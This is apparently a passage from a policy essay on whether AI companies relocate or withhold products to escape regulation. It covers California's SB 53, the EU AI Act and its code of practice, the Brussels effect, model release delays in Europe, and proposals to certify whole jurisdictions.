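Pollman asks why companies don't exploit differences between legal systems more often, since those differences are everywhere. Part of her answer is that a company usually cannot choose one law by itself. It has to choose a place, which comes with other laws, skilled workers, investors, customers and a reputation. Founders also care about where they live. She argues that a search for light rules and low costs would not easily explain why so many technology companies start and grow in San Francisco, New York and Seattle.

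When Amazon searched for a second headquarters, many cities offered it generous deals, but it chose the areas around Washington and New York, two of the country's most expensive. It then dropped the New York site after a public outcry. Pollman treats public acceptance as a separate constraint, which she calls "social license." Uber lost its license to operate in London in 2017 partly because it had built software to evade officials elsewhere, and it regained the license only after agreeing to closer oversight.

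Bundling explains why a company might threaten to leave far more often than it leaves. It can easily threaten to leave over a single rule, but leaving means giving up everything else the place offers. Suppose an AI company expects a new rule to cost it $50 million a year, and a move to cost it $200 million a year in lost staff, lost customers and delays. It will stay, but it still has good reason to tell legislators that it might leave.

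Pollman also argues that a law is easier to arbitrage when it is easier to separate from the rest of the bundle. Before Europe's GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms to make its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users. This did not require any engineers to relocate. Critics who look only for closed offices will miss changes like this, which arguably count as innovation arbitrage under Thierer's broader 2018 definition.

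Arbitrage may also seem to fail in some cases because companies have lobbied successfully. Pollman notes that when the law in most places blocks a new business model, companies often try to change the law instead of relocating to avoid it. Uber did this with taxi rules because it wanted to operate in every large city, so one permissive city was of little use.

### AI companies after the state laws

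California and Colorado are the first American tests of whether AI companies move when rules tighten. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Colorado's 2024 law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. No leading developer of frontier models is known to have moved its research or headquarters because of either law.

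Colorado's law is a poor test because none of those developers had its headquarters in the state, and the legislature postponed the law in 2025 before anyone had to comply. California's law is a better test because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The fact that companies stayed under such a light rule is weak evidence of what they would do under licensing. Thierer could reasonably say that California kept them from leaving by choosing the milder law.

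The nearest thing to an exception is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to Texas-based SpaceX. But Musk announced SpaceX's move from California in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53, and said the last straw was a state law about gender identity in schools. Moves prompted by tax are also easy to mistake for a response to AI regulation. A proposed tax on California's billionaires gave some founders a separate reason to leave the state.

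The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California if state officials blocked the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The dispute concerned charity law, not AI safety. The possibility of exit may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position, as Hirschman would predict, but the dispute ended in October when the state's attorney general announced an agreement that included the company's commitment to stay in California.

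### People, code and computing power

Some parts of an AI developer can move faster than others, and code moves fastest. When the file-sharing service Kazaa faced litigation in the Netherlands in the early 2000s, its founders sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Legal services such as Apple's iTunes eventually overtook Kazaa, Pollman notes, so avoiding the law did not secure the business. But the sale did keep the software available, which would matter most if the software were dangerous.

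In principle, people can move almost as easily, but researchers have families and visas to consider, and many want to work near others in their field. Pollman credits part of California's success to labor law that makes it easy to change employers. An AI company that moves its legal headquarters to another country might therefore leave much of its talent behind, because employees who don't want to move can take jobs with local rivals.

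Large data centers are the slowest to move because they need land, power and many advanced chips. A country short of chips or power cannot quickly make up for the shortage by relaxing its rules.

But the need for computing power may not keep developers in place as much as this suggests. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips. These algorithms exist as code and researchers' knowledge, and both can cross a border in a day.

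SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. By a rough calculation, a site drawing 45 megawatts could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, and many countries could host a site of that size. It would need about 32,000 chips, each drawing roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and runs at 40% of it. A training run ten times as large would need ten times the chips and power to finish as quickly, and fewer countries could host it.

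Besides training a model, however, a leading developer needs computing power to run the experiments that produce better algorithms and to serve its customers. A company could move its researchers abroad and have them use American data centers over the internet. The move would avoid an American licensing rule that applied only where the researchers work, but not one that applied wherever the chips are.

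## Do strict rules follow firms that move?

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. Some rules apply where the work happens, as the FAA's rules on drone tests did, so Amazon could avoid them by testing abroad. Other rules apply where a company sells its product, and it can escape those only by giving up its customers there. If George Hotz had moved Comma.ai to Shenzhen, American safety law would still have covered every kit he sold to an American driver.

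The United States could require a license to train a large AI model on American soil, but a developer could then train it abroad and sell it to Americans anyway. If the license were instead required to offer the model to Americans, developers would need one wherever they were based.

### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates sales. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union." It also covers companies outside the EU when someone uses their system's output inside it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that this second provision was partly meant to stop organizations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. But it could also bring a developer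 in India under the Act because somebody shared one piece of its AI-generated content on social media in Europe.

The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so a European lab that still plans to sell in Europe gains little by moving abroad.

### When a rule spreads

Anu Bradford's Brussels effect goes a step further. EU rules can change what companies sell outside the EU, either because companies apply the rules worldwide (the de facto effect) or because other governments copy them (the de jure effect). In her 2012 article and 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, she gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

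1. The market is large enough that companies don't want to leave it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers.
5. Companies find it too costly to make different versions for different regions.

Bradford's fourth condition brings her close to Thierer. Both expect that if a rule covers something mobile, some of it will move to escape the rule. Bradford says capital can leave when a government taxes or regulates it, but consumers stay. She thinks much of EU regulation applies to sales to 450 million consumers, who won't move to avoid it.

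Suppose a firm earns 30 a year in a strict market and 70 elsewhere, and complying with the strict market's rule costs 10 a year. Moving its headquarters saves nothing, because the rule applies to its sales. Leaving the market saves 10 but loses 30, so the firm leaves only if complying costs more than 30.

A firm that stays in the strict market must decide what to sell everywhere else. Suppose a laxer version for other markets would cost 5 a year to maintain, while applying the strict rule everywhere would cost 3 in extra expenses and lost sales. The firm then sells the strict version worldwide and earns 87, compared with 85 if it sells two versions and 70 if it leaves the strict market. If the laxer version cost only 1 to maintain, the firm would sell two versions, and the rule would have no effect abroad.

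The Brussels effect amounts to negative leakage. If a rule cuts a risky activity by 40 units at home, and companies cut it by another 10 abroad because they sell the same version everywhere, the leakage rate is −25% and the world total falls by 50 units.

### What two researchers forecast in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of these conditions to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more and noted that multinationals dominate the industry, both of which favor a de facto effect. But they expected it for only some products, depending largely on whether compliance requires "early forking," or changing a system near the start of its development. Early forking makes it expensive to maintain two versions, while versions that differ only by a disclaimer at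 the start of a chat cost almost nothing to maintain.

The table compares their de facto forecasts with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Type of system | Forecast of a de facto effect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely, where the requirements are new | Untested: high-risk duties start in August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Untested: duties start in December 2027 |
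| Remote biometric identification, legal technology | Perhaps | Untested: duties start in December 2027 |
| Regional or government uses, such as policing and education | Unlikely | Untested: duties start in December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code |
| Disclosure that content or a chatbot is AI | Likely for some | Meta accepted a separate EU code on labeling |

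Most of the forecast is untested because the EU postponed the requirements it covered. The two researchers expected the clearest effects in high-risk systems, but no company has yet had to decide whether to sell a compliant medical device or hiring tool worldwide.

They also expected other governments, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, to copy parts of the Act, but thought the US federal government was unlikely to. That looks roughly right. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Vietnam passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill a year earlier, though Canada's bill on high-impact systems died in January 2025. As they expected, Congress has passed nothing similar.

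"Copied" may be too strong a word for these laws. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, while fines under the AI Act can reach tens of millions of euros. Siegmann and Anderljung also caution that it is hard to tell a country that imitates the EU from one that responds to the same problem in a similar way.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu doubt that other countries copying the Act would serve the EU's own goals. They argue that the Act borrows its methods from product safety law, which was built to check whether machines and toys are safe and gives limited protection to values such as fundamental rights. Countries that copy the Act would copy this weakness too, and might then see less need for instruments that protect rights better. So even a successful Brussels effect could spread a poor rule, which would be harder to correct once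 other countries had built it into their own law.

### Who signed the code

General-purpose models provide the best test so far, because their developers' duties under EU law began in August 2025. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and the current list includes no major Chinese developers.

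Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI. Its global affairs chief said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews (2025)). Meta must still comply with the Act in some other way if it offers its models in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

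OpenAI signed the code even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had talked about leaving the EU. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. By July 2026 the company was explaining how its safety work matched the code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Leaving the European market would have let OpenAI escape the rule, but it would also have meant giving up its European revenue.

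These signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was final, so the code partly requires what they were already doing. The EU changed their behavior elsewhere only where the code requires more. A stronger sign of the EU's reach came in November 2026, when the Commission asked both companies how many recent safety incidents they had had, how Europe was affected and how they had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer normally trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so if these questions lead to safer training, customers everywhere will get the safer model.

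### Products that Europe got late or not at all

Companies can also respond to a rule on sales by withholding the product. The best data come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% were late or never arrived in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo (2026)). Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the world's most capable model, although European developers could build on it from the first day. Delays have generally become less common.

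The GDPR was the main regulatory cause of the delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any models, but warned that enforcement might change this. The findings therefore support Thierer's complaint that European regulation disadvantages Europeans, but there is still little evidence about the effects of the AI Act, the law he criticizes most.

The most prominent recent case involves another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms. In June 2026 Apple announced that that year's software update would bring its new assistant to Macs in Europe, but not to iPhones and iPads. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*). The European Commission blamed Apple. In October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that Europeans would wait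 about five more months at best, and he saw the delay as a way for Apple to put pressure on the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

Siegmann and Anderljung guessed that much of the DMA would not spread, because companies could treat Europe differently at low cost. Apple's decision fits that guess. It also shows that a large company can put pressure on a regulator without relocating anyone, as long as it can withstand its European customers' disappointment for a while.

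### Did competitive pressure postpone the AI Act?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

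Competition may explain why the EU delayed its AI Act rules. Draghi's 2024 report had criticized the Act as a burden on European companies, and in July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The US government was also pressing the EU to go easier on American firms. If fear of falling behind led to the delay, Thierer's mechanism worked through politics, and a study that counted relocations would have missed it. Scholars of trade and the environment use the term "regulatory chill" when governments hold back from strict rules because they fear losing business, whether or not any business would have left.

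The other explanation is that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, which the Commission gave as a reason for postponement. Even a firm supporter of the Act might not want to enforce duties that companies don't yet know how to meet.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the public record doesn't show how much each matters. Even under competitive pressure, the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much better evidence for the competitive explanation.

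### Can Thierer's two warnings both be right?

In 2014 and 2016, Thierer warned governments with strict rules that innovators would move away. By 2025 he was warning of the Brussels effect and the Sacramento effect, his name for the spread of rules from California and other large states to the whole country. That September he said that the idea of states as laboratories fails when "just one or two large states" set the standard for everyone. He proposes preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. But if developers could escape California's rules by moving to Texas, they would have much less need for a federal law.

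Distinguishing where a company works from where it sells resolves much of this tension. Thierer's best early examples, drone and driverless car tests, involved permits to do something in a particular place. The state AI laws he now opposes mostly depend on whom a company serves. Colorado's, for instance, covers developers that do business in the state, wherever their offices are. A company can move its tests to another place more easily than it can stop selling in a state.

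This does not resolve everything, because some of Thierer's early examples were also rules on sales. A genetic testing company that moved to London would still have needed American regulators' permission to sell its tests to Americans. It could have started with British customers instead, which counts as arbitrage under his broad 2018 definition, but the American rule would have kept protecting Americans or, as Thierer would see it, frustrating them.

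Thierer comes closest to reconciling these positions in his September testimony, where he distinguishes between developing AI and using it. He would have Congress block state rules on how companies develop frontier models, while states could still punish harmful uses under general laws. This is a reasonable way to divide authority, but because it concerns the stage at which a rule applies, it doesn't explain why innovators who could once move away from strict rules now need protection from them.

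A footnote in the same testimony quotes the legal scholar Dan Burk, who argued in 1997 that if online services all follow the strictest state's rules, no state can experiment with lighter regulation. This is a good argument for preemption. It also means that arbitrage between American states cannot work for such services, which conflicts with Thierer's 2016 book, where states compete for innovators.

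Thierer can object that rules may be futile if companies can escape them. For rules that companies can't escape, he needs a different objection: they may be too costly, or may bind people who had no vote on them. If California's safety rules govern the whole industry, they may also make the whole country safer, and Congress would have to weigh that benefit against the cost before preempting them.

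Thierer's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws has a similar problem. If every company followed the strictest state, there would be one national standard in practice. The patchwork is a burden where states' rules conflict, or where each state is strictest about something different and companies have to meet every demand at once. This was a fair worry in 2025, when more than 1,000 AI bills were pending by Thierer's count, though most bills never become law.

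Supporters of state regulation reply that variety is useful. Researchers quoted in University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* argue that states can try out solutions and others can copy the ones that work. This argument depends on the Sacramento effect being weak, since nobody can compare results if all companies already follow California. Preemption would also not change EU rules. Even if Congress repealed every American AI rule, OpenAI would still have to comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe.

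### Certification as a condition of market access

Rules on sales don't cover a developer that trains a dangerous model in a lax country and never offers it in a strict one, even though an accident or attack involving the model could still harm the strict country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a way to narrow this gap. An international organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, according to how well they regulate AI. Member countries would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to them.

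This would reverse the incentive for arbitrage. A country that relaxed its rules to attract developers would lose its certification, and the developers who moved there would lose their customers in every member country. In the illustration above, if member countries accounted for 80 of the firm's 100 in earnings, moving to an uncertified haven would pay only if it saved the firm more than 80.

Two months before this proposal, Thierer objected to global controls on the grounds that rival powers won't accept limits on their own AI while their adversaries advance. This objection applies less to certification than to a treaty that needs everyone's consent, because certification penalizes countries that stay out. But certification needs the largest markets to join. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the United States and the EU together account for more than half of AI spending, so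 the two could put heavy pressure on other countries, far more than the EU could alone.

China is a harder case because its dominant technology companies did most of their business at home when the two researchers wrote, so losing foreign customers would have hurt them less than it would hurt an American developer. Import bans are also difficult to enforce against models that anyone can download, and the best of those are now Chinese. The proposal does not cover military AI, where Thierer's point about rivalry is most persuasive.

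The United States has not agreed to anything like this either. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, writes that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, but had so far failed to persuade President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered an opening, but that it would take time.
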